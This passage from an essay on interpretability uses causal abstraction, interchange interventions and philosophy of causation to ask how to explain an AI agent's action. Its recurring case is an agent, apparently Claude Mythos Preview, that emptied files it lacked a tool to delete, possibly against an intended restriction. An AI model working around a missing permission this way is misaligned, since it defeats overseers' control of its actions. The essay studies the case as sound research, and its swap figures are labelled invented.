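Sometimes a single position determines what the model writes many tokens later. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the second with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced that word to the line break after the first line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Changing these features at the line break changed the ending, but changing them at other positions had no effect. The team found such planning in about half the poems it examined.

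If the choice to empty the files also happened at one position, a researcher could study it there, but that position would be harder to find than in a couplet. The rhyme in a couplet shows which word to trace back from, whereas an agent's transcript may run to thousands of tokens, with nothing to mark the word on which the rest depended.

A model also chooses each token partly at random, from probabilities that the network computes. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that developers had trained to have odd habits, such as urging people to vote. After the model listed some law schools, they had it continue 50 times from the same point. It advised calling the emergency services in 42% of the continuations and voting in 56%. A graph can show why both were likely, but not why a particular run produced one rather than the other.

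When the researchers suppressed the features connected with these habits, the two figures fell to 6% and 0%. They counted what whole passages contained, so the result holds for the behaviour and not just for one token. Steering tests on the emptied files would give the same kind of evidence, which would help someone investigating an action more than a graph of any one of its tokens.

### Where the situational sentence falls

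The sentence about the files contains three claims that are easy to confuse with Marr's levels. The system was trying to finish a change that required deleting files (an aim), it noticed that it had no tool for this (a representation), and it therefore emptied them (an event on a particular occasion).

The aim is much more specific than a claim at the computational level, though it sounds like one. Ku and colleagues start from the problem of predicting the next token, which is the same whether the model is editing code or writing a poem. Even if we add everything else developers trained the model to do, we learn what it generally does well, not what it was aiming for in this run. "Noticed" involves a representation, so it belongs mainly to the algorithmic level, and research at the implementation level could show where in the network that representation is.

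The event doesn't belong to any of the levels, because they describe what a system does whenever it works. If a customer asks why a cash register's total was too high at ten past five, the answer may be that the cashier scanned the milk twice. Someone could know everything about the register at all three levels without knowing that. Likewise, even with a complete general account of Claude Mythos Preview, the engineers would have needed the transcript and the configuration of the scenario to learn that the deletion tool was missing.

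Two other proposals come closer to the claim that a system noticed something and therefore acted. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, argued in a 1980 address that computer scientists, who described machines in terms of devices, circuits and programs, were missing a level of description. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1981) places this level directly above programs. At this level, a system is an agent with knowledge, goals and a body that can act. It follows a principle of rationality, selecting an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals.

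This is very close to local rationality, except that it leaves out attention. Newell's agent has no limit on how much it can know and never forgets anything, and his account has no notion of what comes to mind at a given moment. The agent can learn that a scanner is down, but the knowledge level can't describe a nurse who knows the procedure for a broken scanner and doesn't think of it in time. Accident investigators see such cases constantly.

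Newell also stressed that an agent's knowledge and goals often do not determine what it does, which he called radical incompleteness. His example was Frank Stockton's story about a princess who knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which a beautiful rival. Her lover has to open one, and she nods towards a door. Even if we knew everything she knew, we could not work out which door she chose, because her goals conflict.

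The two interpretations of the emptied files show the same problem. Suppose the system took the missing tool for an accident and wanted to finish the change. Emptying the files serves that goal, so Newell's principle selects it, along with any other action that would achieve the same result. Suppose instead that the system took the absence for a prohibition, and wanted both to finish the change and to respect prohibitions. No action serves both goals. We can describe this conflict at the knowledge level, but we have to look at the system's workings to find out why it acted on one goal rather than the other.

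On Newell's view, however, no part of those workings is itself the knowledge. He defined knowledge by its function, as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. He argued that a finite structure cannot hold all the truths an agent might act on. A chess player can work out indefinitely many facts about a position, and it makes little sense to ask where each of them is stored. If Newell is right, a researcher should not expect to find one feature that constitutes knowing that the tool is missing. The knowledge would depend on what the whole network can do with the information.

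The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn was more committed to representations inside the system. He suggested, as a hypothesis behind the computational view of mind, that roughly what we call perceiving, reasoning and acting forms a domain with its own vocabulary, which he described as symbolic or algorithmic. According to *The Cognitive Vocabulary*, part of a LibreTexts online textbook, he later distinguished three levels. The physical level concerns the material properties of symbols, the symbolic level concerns the formal rules for manipulating them, and the semantic level concerns their meaning. He argued that we can state the regularities that rationally connect beliefs, goals and actions only at the semantic level.

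Both Newell and Pylyshyn therefore explain behaviour by what a system knows and wants, but to say that a system knows something, Newell requires only that its behaviour fit the description, while Pylyshyn requires internal states that carry the content. "Was trying to finish the change" could be a claim of Newell's kind. "Noticed that the tool was missing" seems to need something like Pylyshyn's account, since it implies that something happened inside the system at a certain point. Deciding what would have to happen there raises questions about beliefs and goals that need separate treatment.

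Pylyshyn might have objected to using his level here. In 1988 he and the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that models built from networks of simple units are not genuinely cognitive, because the only principled relation between their meaningful parts is that some make others more or less active. They held that thoughts have components a mind can recombine, so anyone who can think one thought can think related ones. The swap from Texas to California is some evidence against their claim about networks, since the rest of the procedure worked on the new state much as it had on the old one. But replacing one state with another falls far short of showing the general ability they had in mind.

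LibreTexts also raises an objection to Pylyshyn's claim that the semantic level is independent. People who build symbolic models of the mind write formal rules that manipulate symbols without regard to their meaning, and if the rules are good, the results make sense. A program that follows the rules of arithmetic gives true answers, and the meaning of the numbers contributes nothing further. A sceptic can make the same argument about a neural network.

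### Whether a complete circuit would make the sentence redundant

Suppose that researchers one day trace everything in the network that led to the emptied files. It may seem that there would then be nothing left for the situational sentence to explain. The argument has four steps:

1. The state of the network guarantees what it does next.
2. The complete circuit account describes that state.
3. The system's registering that the tool was missing is distinct from the state so described.
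4. If something guarantees an outcome, anything distinct from it is causally irrelevant to the outcome.

It follows that registering the missing tool made no difference, and the word "therefore" in the sentence is false.

The first premise needs correcting, because the network computes probabilities, a random draw picks the token, and the emptied files also depended on software outside the network. We can fix this by including the draw and the surroundings in whatever guarantees the outcome. But the surroundings include the bug that removed the tool, which the engineers want to know about and no circuit contains. The second premise is false of every method available now, since attribution graphs leave out a lot, but we can grant it for the sake of argument.

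That leaves the last two premises, which the philosopher Stephen Yablo argued don't work together. He calls the fourth premise the exclusion principle. In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, he illustrates its appeal with a boy from a Ray Bradbury novel who stands in a tower at dawn, giving orders to the town. The courthouse clock booms after the boy's order, but its gears, which are separate from the order, would have made it boom anyway, so the order is irrelevant.

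A pigeon has been trained to peck at anything red. Someone shows her a scarlet patch and she pecks at it. The patch's redness was relevant, because she had learned to peck at red things. But the exclusion principle implies that it was irrelevant. The patch's being scarlet guaranteed that she would peck, and being red is distinct from being scarlet, since many red things are not scarlet. The principle fails because redness and scarlet, unlike the boy's order and the gears, are not separate things that compete. A scarlet patch is red by being scarlet, and Yablo thinks mental states are related to brain states in a similar way.

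He goes further and argues that red is the better candidate for the cause, because the pigeon would still have pecked if the patch had been red but not scarlet. In Yablo's terms, redness screens off scarlet from the pecking. A cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes enough to bring about the effect and nothing the effect didn't need. "Red" is proportional. "Scarlet" is too specific, and "brightly coloured" is too general because the pigeon would have ignored a bright green patch.

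In the file example, the exact pattern of activations corresponds to scarlet, and registering that the tool is missing corresponds to red. Researchers could test this comparison by rewording the list of tools, changing the programming language, or putting the same task in a longer conversation, so that the activations differ while the tool is still missing. If the model still empties files in all these versions, and stops when the tool is there, the details of the original activations were not needed. If a small change of wording stops it, the situational sentence gives the wrong cause.

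*Crimson brain, red mind* argues against comparing minds to colours, on the grounds that the relation between mental and physical states fails conditions that red and scarlet meet. One condition is that a property can't be a specific form of more than one general property. The same activations in a network could well be a way of both registering a missing tool and planning a file edit, so the network would seem to break this rule too. Yablo could probably give up the analogy with colours and keep proportionality, which requires only that we can ask what would have happened if the general condition had held without the specific one.

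*Mental Causation and the Determination Relation* argues that Yablo's observations are weaker than he thought but point to a better answer in terms of contrasts. On this approach, a cause explains why one thing happened rather than another. The missing tool explains why the model emptied the files rather than deleting them, but not why it emptied them rather than stopping to report the problem, since the model could have done either of those without the tool.

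Facts outside the network raise a different worry about redundancy. "Noticed" implies that the tool really was missing. But if the list of tools had been wrong and a working deletion tool had been available, the activations and the command could have been exactly the same, so the truth of what the system registered seems to add nothing to the explanation. Yablo's reply uses Timothy Williamson's example of someone who keeps digging in a mine because he knows that it contains gold. If he merely believed it because of a false report about where the gold lay, he would probably discover the mistake and stop. Similarly, an agent that noticed a real absence will find the tool missing each time it checks, while one that misread the list may find the tool on its second attempt and use it. So the truth of what the agent registered makes a difference over several steps, even if it makes none to a single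 command.

### Differences that a general cause can hide

Preferring the more general cause can lump together cases that ought to be kept apart. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* uses an idea from machine learning to state precisely when this happens. Write p(Y | do(x)) for the probabilities of the outcomes Y when someone intervenes to put the cause into state x. Two states x₁ and x₂ belong together exactly when p(Y = y | do(x₁)) = p(Y = y | do(x₂)) for every outcome y. The best description of the cause has one value for each group of states that belong together. For the pigeon, every shade of red leads to pecking and every other colour to none, so there are two groups, red and not red.

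Suppose instead that the pigeon always pecks at crimson and pecks at scarlet one time in five. Making the patch red would then have no definite effect, because the probability of pecking would be 1 or 0.2 depending on the shade. "She pecked because it was red" would leave out the shade, which anyone trying to predict her behaviour needs to know.

The description "the system registered that the tool was missing" may hide such a difference, because a system could register the absence as an accident or as a prohibition. Both might lead it to empty the files equally often in this scenario, and if that is the only outcome of interest, the general description would be correct. But Anthropic was also worried about whether the model would disregard restrictions elsewhere, and the two ways of registering the absence probably affect that differently, so they need separate descriptions. The right level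 of detail depends on what the person asking wants to predict or prevent. A sentence that is detailed enough for the engineers who restore the tool may be too general for the people who decide what to train the model on.

Some philosophers doubt that proportionality favours general causes. Franklin-Hall points out that we could describe the pigeon's situation by contrasting scarlet with cyan instead of red with everything else. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so this description also tracks her behaviour perfectly. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* replies that the claim about red is more informative because it implies the claim about scarlet and cyan, but not vice versa.

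The objection describes a real risk for experiments on AI systems. Comparing one run in which the tool is missing with one in which it is present is like comparing scarlet with cyan. The model may act differently in the two runs, and the researcher may attribute this to the missing tool when something else about the two prompts caused it. Only many varied runs of each kind can support the more general claim.

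Researchers who trace circuits already face this choice of detail. When they merge several features into a "Texas" supernode, they treat them as one cause, and suppressing the whole group doesn't show whether its members have different effects. Labels for single features can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first took a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" to be a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The two are easy to confuse in ordinary text, but 7 plus 8 also gives a sum that ends in 5. They could detect the mistake because they could check the feature on every sum in the range they studied. No one can list every way a tool might be missing, so a claim that a group of activations stands for "the tool is missing" has to rest on tests of a sample. Causal abstraction offers a formal way to state what those tests must show.

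## Causal abstraction: when a high-level account is true of a network

"The agent registered that the deletion tool was missing, and therefore emptied the files" describes a mechanism with a few named parts, while the network has a vast number of unnamed ones. Causal abstraction requires an intervention on the mechanism and the corresponding intervention on the network to have matching effects. If they do for every intervention in a stated range, the mechanism is a true account of the network over that range.

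### Causal models and interventions

A causal model can describe both the network and the small mechanism. Geiger and colleagues define a causal model M = (V, F) as a set V of variables, each with its possible values, and a set F of mechanisms, one for each variable. A mechanism computes its variable's value from the values of other variables or, for an input, returns a constant. To run the model, we start from the constants and work forward until every variable has a value. Run(M) is the resulting list of values.

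Their example is a puzzle that psychologists have given to children, chimpanzees and pigeons. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Chimpanzees can solve it, but pigeons have not shown that they can. One obvious way to solve it is to check whether each pair matches and then compare the two results.

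As a causal model, this procedure has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. The variable B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, and B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1, meaning "alike", if B₁ and B₂ are equal. On the input (1, 0, 0, 1) neither pair matches, so B₁ and B₂ are both 0 and C is 1.

An intervention changes one or more mechanisms. The simplest kind replaces a mechanism with a constant. Suppose we fix B₂ at 1 while the input stays at (1, 0, 0, 1). The second pair still doesn't match, but C depends on the pair only through B₂, so C changes to 0. M_i is the model M after intervention i.

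### When two models match

Call the network L, for low-level, and the small mechanism H, for high-level. Comparing them takes two translations. One, written τ, turns a complete state of L into a complete state of H. The other, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. The model H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the resulting state into a high-level state. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the small mechanism and run that. The two high-level states must be the same.

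The translations don't have to cover everything that could happen in the network, but every state of H must correspond to something in L. Geiger and colleagues also require that interventions on two different variables give the same result in either order, and that a second intervention on the same variable override the first.

Constructive abstraction ties each high-level variable to a particular place in the network, which exact transformation alone doesn't do. It assigns each high-level variable X its own group of low-level variables, Π_X, and a map π_X that computes the value of X from the values in that group. The groups can't overlap, and low-level variables that belong to no group are ignored. The groups and maps form an alignment map, which determines τ and ω. If the equation above holds for this τ and ω, H is a constructive abstraction of L.

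Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) prove in *Causal Abstraction* that such an alignment can be built in three steps: dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that don't need separating. They compare the last step to treating all shades of red alike in Yablo's pigeon example.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger and colleagues built a neural network that solves the puzzle about pairs. It has thirteen variables, namely four inputs x₁ to x₄, two rows of four hidden units, and an output Y. Each unit multiplies the values in the previous row by fixed weights, adds them up, and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. The first hidden row computes

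h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

At most one of h₁ and h₂ can be above zero, so their sum is the size of the difference between the first two inputs. Write a = |x₁ − x₂| for this difference and b = |x₃ − x₄| for the difference in the second pair. The second hidden row computes max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), a and b. The output unit gives these four the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so

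Y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

The network answers "alike" if Y is 0 and "not alike" if Y is above 0. When only the first pair differs, b is 0 and the expression equals 0.01a, a small positive number. When both pairs differ by the same amount, |a − b| is 0 and the expression is negative, so Y is 0.

To align this network with the procedure, we match each input to its counterpart. We match B₁ to the group {h₁, h₂}, with B₁ equal to 1 when h₁ = h₂, and match B₂ to {h₃, h₄} in the same way. We match C to Y, with C equal to 1 when Y ≤ 0. We leave the second hidden row unmatched.

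To test B₁, we first run the network on (1, 1, 0, 0), where both pairs match, so h₁ and h₂ are both 0. We then run it on (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first pair differs, so h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. Finally, we run the first input again, but replace h₁ and h₂ with their values from the second. The difference a is now 1 inside the network, although x₁ and x₂ are still equal, and Y becomes 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer changes from "alike" to "not alike". The same swap in the procedure changes both B₁ and C from 1 to 0, so the two models agree.

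| Input | a | b | Before the final ReLU | Network's answer | Procedure's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | alike | alike |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) with h₁, h₂ from (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | not alike | not alike |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | alike | alike |
| (200, 0, 1, 0) | 200 | 1 | 0.01 | not alike | alike |

As long as the inputs are 0 or 1, a and b can only be 0 or 1 whatever we swap, so checking their four combinations covers every possible swap. The network and the procedure both answer "not alike" when exactly one of a and b is 1, and "alike" otherwise.

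The account fails in the last row of the table. In (200, 0, 1, 0) neither pair matches, so the right answer is "alike". But |a − b| is 199 and 0.99(a + b) is 198.99, so the expression equals 0.01 and the network answers incorrectly. When a is larger than b, the expression equals 0.01a − 1.99b. The network therefore fails when both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other.

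The procedure accepts only 0 and 1 and the alignment has no translation for 200, so formally this isn't a counterexample. But anyone told that the network checks whether each pair matches would expect it to handle larger numbers. Testing might not correct that expectation, because a researcher could try all 1.6 billion inputs made of whole numbers from 0 to 199 without finding a wrong answer.

The range also limits which internal states the account covers. Suppose we set h₁ and h₂ both to 1. The alignment maps them to a matching pair because they are equal, but the network adds them, gets a difference of 2 and classifies the pair as different. No input puts the network in this state. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat constructive abstraction as a claim about interventions that keep the network in states its actual inputs produce.

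### Swapping activations and counting the results

The test of B₁ was an interchange intervention, which replaces part of a network's activations on one input, the base, with those it has on another, the source. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) explain in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that the source input and the high-level model together determine what the replacement values stand for. If we had invented the activations, we would have to guess what they meant.

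Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. For a list D of base and source pairs,

IIA = (1/|D|) × the number of pairs in D for which the two outputs agree after the swap.

If every source input is the same as its base input, the swaps change nothing, and the figure is the share of inputs on which the network and the high-level account agree without any intervention.

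Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues hand-built a larger network for the puzzle, with 24 hidden units and three possible shapes for each object. This gives 81 possible inputs and 6,561 ways to pair a base input with a source input. Swapping both intermediate variables at once, each from its own source, gives 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. The procedure holds in all of them, as their published code verifies.

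No one can test every pair of inputs to a language model, so researchers choose which pairs to use, and the score depends on their choice.

### An invented model of the emptied files

We can illustrate how this could work for an action with a high-level model of the episode in which Claude Mythos Preview emptied files it had no tool to delete. Anthropic has published no such test, and the high-level model, the swaps and all the figures here are invented.

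The high-level model has four variables:

- Missing is 1 if the agent has no deletion tool.
- Required is 1 if the task involves deleting a file.
- Registered is 1 if Missing and Required are both 1, and 0 otherwise.
- Action depends on Required and Registered. If no deletion is required, the agent makes an ordinary edit. If deletion is required and Registered is 0, it calls the deletion tool. If deletion is required and Registered is 1, it empties the file.

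A researcher proposes that a group of activations stands for Registered, and runs 200 swaps on it. In one kind of swap, the base run has a deletion tool and the source run lacks one. Under the high-level model, the agent should then empty the file, even though it could delete it. In another kind, the source run has the tool and the base run lacks it, so the agent should try to call a tool that isn't there.

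The remaining two kinds should change nothing. In one, the source run lacks the tool but doesn't need it, so Registered is 0, as it is in the base run. This checks whether the activations represent only that a tool is missing, regardless of whether the task requires it. In the other, the source is a reworded version of the base task.

The rival model drops Registered and lets Action depend directly on Missing and Required. Both models give the same action in every ordinary run, so no number of transcripts could distinguish them. Taken strictly, the rival includes no claim about activations, so no swap inside the network can be evidence against it. Pîslar and colleagues call a model like this trivial, because it is perfectly accurate and leaves the network as a black box. We can make the rival testable by adding the claim that the proposed activations do not affect the choice. It then implies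 that the swap will not change the agent's action.

| Base run | Source run | Expected if Registered is real | Swaps | Fits the model with Registered | Fits the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool present, deletion required | Tool missing, deletion required | empties the file | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Tool missing, deletion required | Tool present, deletion required | calls the deletion tool | 60 | 39 | 21 |
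| Tool present, deletion required | Tool missing, no deletion required | calls the deletion tool | 40 | 37 | 37 |
| Tool present, deletion required | Same situation, reworded | calls the deletion tool | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The model with Registered fits 164 of the 200 swaps, an interchange intervention accuracy of 82%. The rival fits 110 (55%), largely because 80 of the swaps should change nothing under either model. The models disagree on the other 120, which test the rival's claim about the activations. The model with Registered fits 87 of these (72.5%) and the rival fits 33 (27.5%).

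Suppose the researcher adds 600 more swaps between reworded versions of the same task, and the agent calls the deletion tool in all of them. The model with Registered rises to 95.5% accuracy and its rival to about 89%, but the added swaps don't help anyone choose between the two. So an accuracy figure means little unless the researcher also reports which swaps it covers and how a rival did on the same ones.

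These swaps also don't show what the activations represent. They might represent "there is an obstacle" or "empty the file", a plan the agent forms after registering the obstacle. Both would produce the same results in the table. The accuracy figure can't distinguish them because, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) points out, it uses only the high-level model's output, not its inner variables.

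A further experiment could test whether the activations carry the obstacle or the plan. The researcher would tell the agent in the base run to report any missing tool to the user, then patch in activations from a run without that instruction, in which the agent emptied the file. The agent should report a missing tool if the activations carry the obstacle, and empty the file if they carry the plan. The high-level model would need another variable for the instruction, and the researcher would have to think of the alternative explanation before designing the test.

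### Finding the activations to swap

In the hand-built network, the units that stand for B₁ were easy to find because someone had put them there. Training rarely produces such neat groups. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a network that had learned the puzzle about pairs from examples. The experimenters could not align the procedure with groups of units, but they could align it with the network after rotating a hidden layer's activation space.

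Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate the need for rotation with a model that stores two values, x₁ and x₂, across two units, tilted by 20 degrees. When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the units hold about 1.28 and 0.60. When both are 0, both units hold 0. Suppose we want to change x₁ from 1 to 0 and leave x₂ at 1. Copying the first unit from the second case gives (0, 0.60), which corresponds to x₁ = −0.20 and x₂ = 0.56, a meaningless state. Copying both units changes x₂ as well. But if we copy only the part of the activations along the direction for x₁, we get (0.34, 0.94), which is what the units hold when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1.

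Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. The researcher first picks a layer and a number of directions, k. The directions are the rows of a matrix R, all at right angles to one another. For a base with activations h_b and a source with activations h_s, the swap produces

h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b),

which replaces the base's component along the k directions with the source's and leaves the rest of the activations as they were. The high-level model supplies the output that should follow from this swap. The search compares it with the network's output, adjusts R to reduce the difference, and repeats this for many pairs while the network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures the interchange intervention accuracy, ideally on pairs that the search has not used.

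Using a learned rotation to search for directions takes less guesswork than grouping features by hand, as Ameisen and colleagues did. But the search is trained to reproduce the high-level model's answers, so it may find directions that produce those answers even if the network doesn't ordinarily use them that way. If the search can use arbitrarily complicated translations instead of rotations, almost any high-level account can be made to fit the network.

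The search also requires a complete high-level model, written as a runnable program, before anyone has studied the network. Such a program is easy to write for addition, but writing one for an agent means committing in advance to an account of how the agent decides.

Muratore and Mathis try to reduce this demand. Their investigator specifies only the answers that a variable can produce and a rule for which of them should follow a swap. The network supplies the probability of each answer. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice question has the labels X, C, P and A, and the network picks the second option. The source question has the labels K, B, Q and D, and the network picks the fourth. If the investigator replaces the first question's values along the directions that carry position with those from the source, the network should answer the first question with A, its fourth label.

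On a standard benchmark, the method performs about as well as ordinary distributed alignment search given the same amount of data and training. On science questions, it tracks the network's own answers, including wrong ones, better than a version trained on the correct answers. This helps explain an action, because an investigator wants to know what the agent took to be true, whether or not it was right. For the emptied files, the list of possible actions might contain calling the deletion tool, emptying the file and reporting the problem. Someone still has to think of these actions, and one missing from the list could go unnoticed.

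### Accounts that are partly true

Exact transformation either holds or fails, and for a trained network it almost always fails somewhere. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore define approximate abstraction, which requires choosing a measure of similarity between high-level states, a probability for each intervention in the test, and a way of summarising the results, such as an average. If the summary value is above a threshold η, the high-level model is an η-approximate abstraction of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case in which similarity is 1 if the two states' outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and the summary is the average.

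A partial score is hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a high-level model that passes 70% of the swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. To study this, they took GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and trained it further on two simple tasks.

In the first task, the model adds three whole numbers from 1 to 10. The researchers tested accounts in which, at a given layer, it still holds the numbers separately, has added two of them, or has added all three. Up to layer 4, accounts with the numbers separate were highly accurate, and by layer 11 only the complete sum remained. In between, the accounts with a partial sum were only partly accurate. The best of them had the model adding the first two numbers first, which makes sense because a language model processes text from left to right. The account with the complete sum was perfectly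 accurate at every layer, but it is trivial, since its only inner variable is the answer.

Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the network holds different quantities for different inputs at the same layer, so they combined several simple models into one. The combined model assigns each input to one of the simple models, or to the trivial model if none of them fits. Its strength is the share of inputs assigned to a model with real internal structure. A combined model can gain accuracy by sending difficult inputs to the trivial model, or cover more inputs by accepting more failed swaps.

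The second task shows the trade-off. The network evaluates 64 variants of logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". At layer 10, when the researchers required every swap to succeed, single high-level models covered at most half of the inputs. One combination of models covered 75%, and another, which included a step from De Morgan's laws for rewriting such expressions, covered 88%. When the researchers required only 80% accuracy, every model, single or combined, covered all the inputs.

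At that threshold, the test no longer separated the candidates, because every competing account could have reached 80% on this task. An accuracy of 82%, like the invented figure for the agent, is therefore little reason to prefer one account over the others.

Combining accounts is attractive for explaining agents. In some runs an agent might empty files because it has registered an obstacle, and in others because training has given it the habit. A situational explanation would then be true of some episodes and false of others that look the same in the transcript. But the method of Pîslar and colleagues sorts inputs by how well the swaps worked, which doesn't show what the inputs in a group have in common. If the engineers found that registering the missing tool mattered in 70% of runs, the finding would be much more useful if they also knew what set those runs apart, for example that the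 list of tools came late in the prompt.

### How far the tests have reached

Researchers have mostly tested causal abstraction on short tasks with a known right answer, such as arithmetic, logic, multiple-choice questions and facts about cities. Geiger and colleagues cite some evidence that the results carry over to new versions of a task. For instance, researchers can use a variable they have located in a model to help predict whether the model will still correctly judge that a price lies between two numbers when the price is in a different currency. An agent's task differs more from these short tasks than a new version of one does. It runs for many steps, its right answer may be unclear, and the agent's early actions change what it sees later.

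The recent experiments closest to the case of the missing tool are in *From Target Selection to Condition Reuse* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026). The researchers gave Alibaba's language model Qwen3.5-27B constructed tasks in which it had to call a tool and select the cheapest service that met certain rules about time or permissions. Each task had two versions of the conditions, A and B, which made different services eligible. After the model read a history with condition A, the researchers added a learned vector to its activations at a single token, near the end of the network, to make it choose as if B held.

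On 128 menus like those used to train the vector, the model chose the right service for B in 119 cases with the vector and 35 without it. An investigator who looked only at these choices might conclude that the vector had changed which condition the model took to be in force.

Sun and Kazakov then rearranged the costs and permissions among the same services. Now the model chose correctly 30 times out of 128 with the vector and 37 times without it. With the vector, it chose the service it had been trained to choose, which was now always wrong, 33 times, compared with 6 times without it. They also asked the model whether particular services were eligible. The vector didn't change the model's replies at all, and for condition B, 24 of 128 were right with or without it. When they stated condition B in the text, 96 were right, so the model could use the condition to answer this question. The vector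 had mainly made the model more likely to name a particular service.

Another of their experiments was effectively an interchange intervention, though they did not call it one. They replaced the activations over the words that listed one profile's permissions with activations from a text that listed different permissions. Doing this at layer 15 of 64 changed the model's judgement about eligibility as intended in 50 of 64 cases where the task used that profile. Where the task used a different profile, 63 of 64 judgements remained correct. A variable representing a profile's permissions should likewise affect the judgement only when the task uses that profile.

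The result needs some caution because the swap barely worked at layer 31, which Sun and Kazakov had chosen in advance for their main test. It raised the number of intended judgements there from 1 to 8 out of 512. The test at layer 15 was secondary, though also planned in advance. Even there, the model got its entire tool call right in only 11 of 64 cases, up from 5. When the text itself contained the different permissions, it got 24 right, so part of the problem is that the model was not very good at the task. Sun and Kazakov stress that these episodes do not represent the work of deployed agents.

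Their method could be applied to the emptied files by swapping activations and then asking the agent other questions. If the activations represent that the delete tool is missing, an agent that receives them should also answer "no" when asked whether it can delete files, and should plan differently for the next file.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that a single vector, at layer 24 of the model it studies, controls whether the model calls a tool. The vector is the average difference in activations between 300 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair called for carrying something out and the other for analysis. Adding the vector made the model call tools in response to prompts for analysis, and subtracting it suppressed calls the model would otherwise have made. But when the researchers tried to reproduce the decision faithfully from a small circuit, they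 found that it depended on computation spread across the network. A vector can therefore control a decision without fully explaining how the network makes it.

In a longer run, a swap at one step has effects that don't appear in the network's next token. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about agents that play games with one another. Later moves depend on the history of earlier ones, so an experimenter who changes one output without regenerating the rest of the game may miss the effect on the outcome. In the file episode, an agent that empties one file after a swap might notice the deletion tool at the next file and use it. The high-level model would need a separate variable for what the agent has registered at each step.

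*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) presents a causal model of an entire run. Its variables are the image, the question, each tool call, each tool result, and the final answer. The researchers intervene by switching off tool use, corrupting every tool result, or replacing the result at a single step. They change only what the network receives from outside and do not align any variable with its activations.

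That division of labour would suit the case of the emptied files. Missing and Required are facts about the scenario, so a researcher can set them by editing the list of tools and the task, then letting the agent run to the end each time. Only Registered needs a swap inside the network. The researcher would have to make that swap at a particular point in the run, regenerate everything after it, and repeat this many times, because an agent's choice of words is partly random. Sun and Kazakov avoided the randomness by always taking the most likely token. The model that emptied the files probably didn't choose tokens that way, and an explanation of what it did has to allow for the other things it might have done.

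## Whether any story can be made to fit a network

An alignment map, which says what activations stand for which variable, connects a high-level account to a network. Researchers choose the map, and if nothing limits their choice they can find one for almost any account. Philosophers call arguments to this effect triviality arguments. Applied to causal abstraction, the argument runs:

1. A system implements an algorithm if some map makes interventions on the system match interventions on the algorithm.
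2. Any map is allowed.
3. Whenever a system and an algorithm give the same answers, such a map exists.
4. So learning that a system implements an algorithm tells us nothing except what answers it gives.

This would undermine situational explanations too. "The agent registered that the tool was missing, and therefore emptied the files" would fit the network, but so would any other account that ends with empty files.

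### A rock that runs a program

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1988, and John Searle published another in 1992. Both argued against the idea that a physical system runs a program if we can match its states to the program's states so that both change in step. Putnam had suggested a similar idea in the 1960s.

Suppose a simple program goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock lying in the sun gets warmer every second, so it is in a different physical state at each of four moments. If we label its first and third states A and its second and fourth states B, the rock has run the program. With enough labels, it could run any program of this kind.

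The rock's labels cover only what actually happened, not what the rock would have done if it had started in B, and they don't divide its state into parts. Chalmers therefore proposed a stricter standard in the 1990s, based on what he called a combinatorial state automaton. The state of such an automaton is a list of components, and its rules determine each component's next value from the current ones. To implement one, a system needs a distinct part for each component, and those parts must affect one another as the rules require, so labelling a warming rock's temperatures isn't enough.

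Constructive abstraction similarly requires each variable to have its own place in the network and interventions to have the right effects. These requirements were supposed to block the triviality argument.

### Why a map always exists

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under some assumptions, any algorithm can be made to fit any neural network if researchers can use any map they like between the two. The fit holds even when they test it by swapping variables. The map reversibly converts a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable of the algorithm. To swap a variable, the researcher replaces its coordinates with those from another input and converts everything back into activations. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation for the conversion, but the theorem allows any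 reversible one, however irregular.

The proof makes five assumptions:

- We can list the possible inputs one by one, as we can with texts.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in a layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough to give every variable of the algorithm a place, in the right order.
- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

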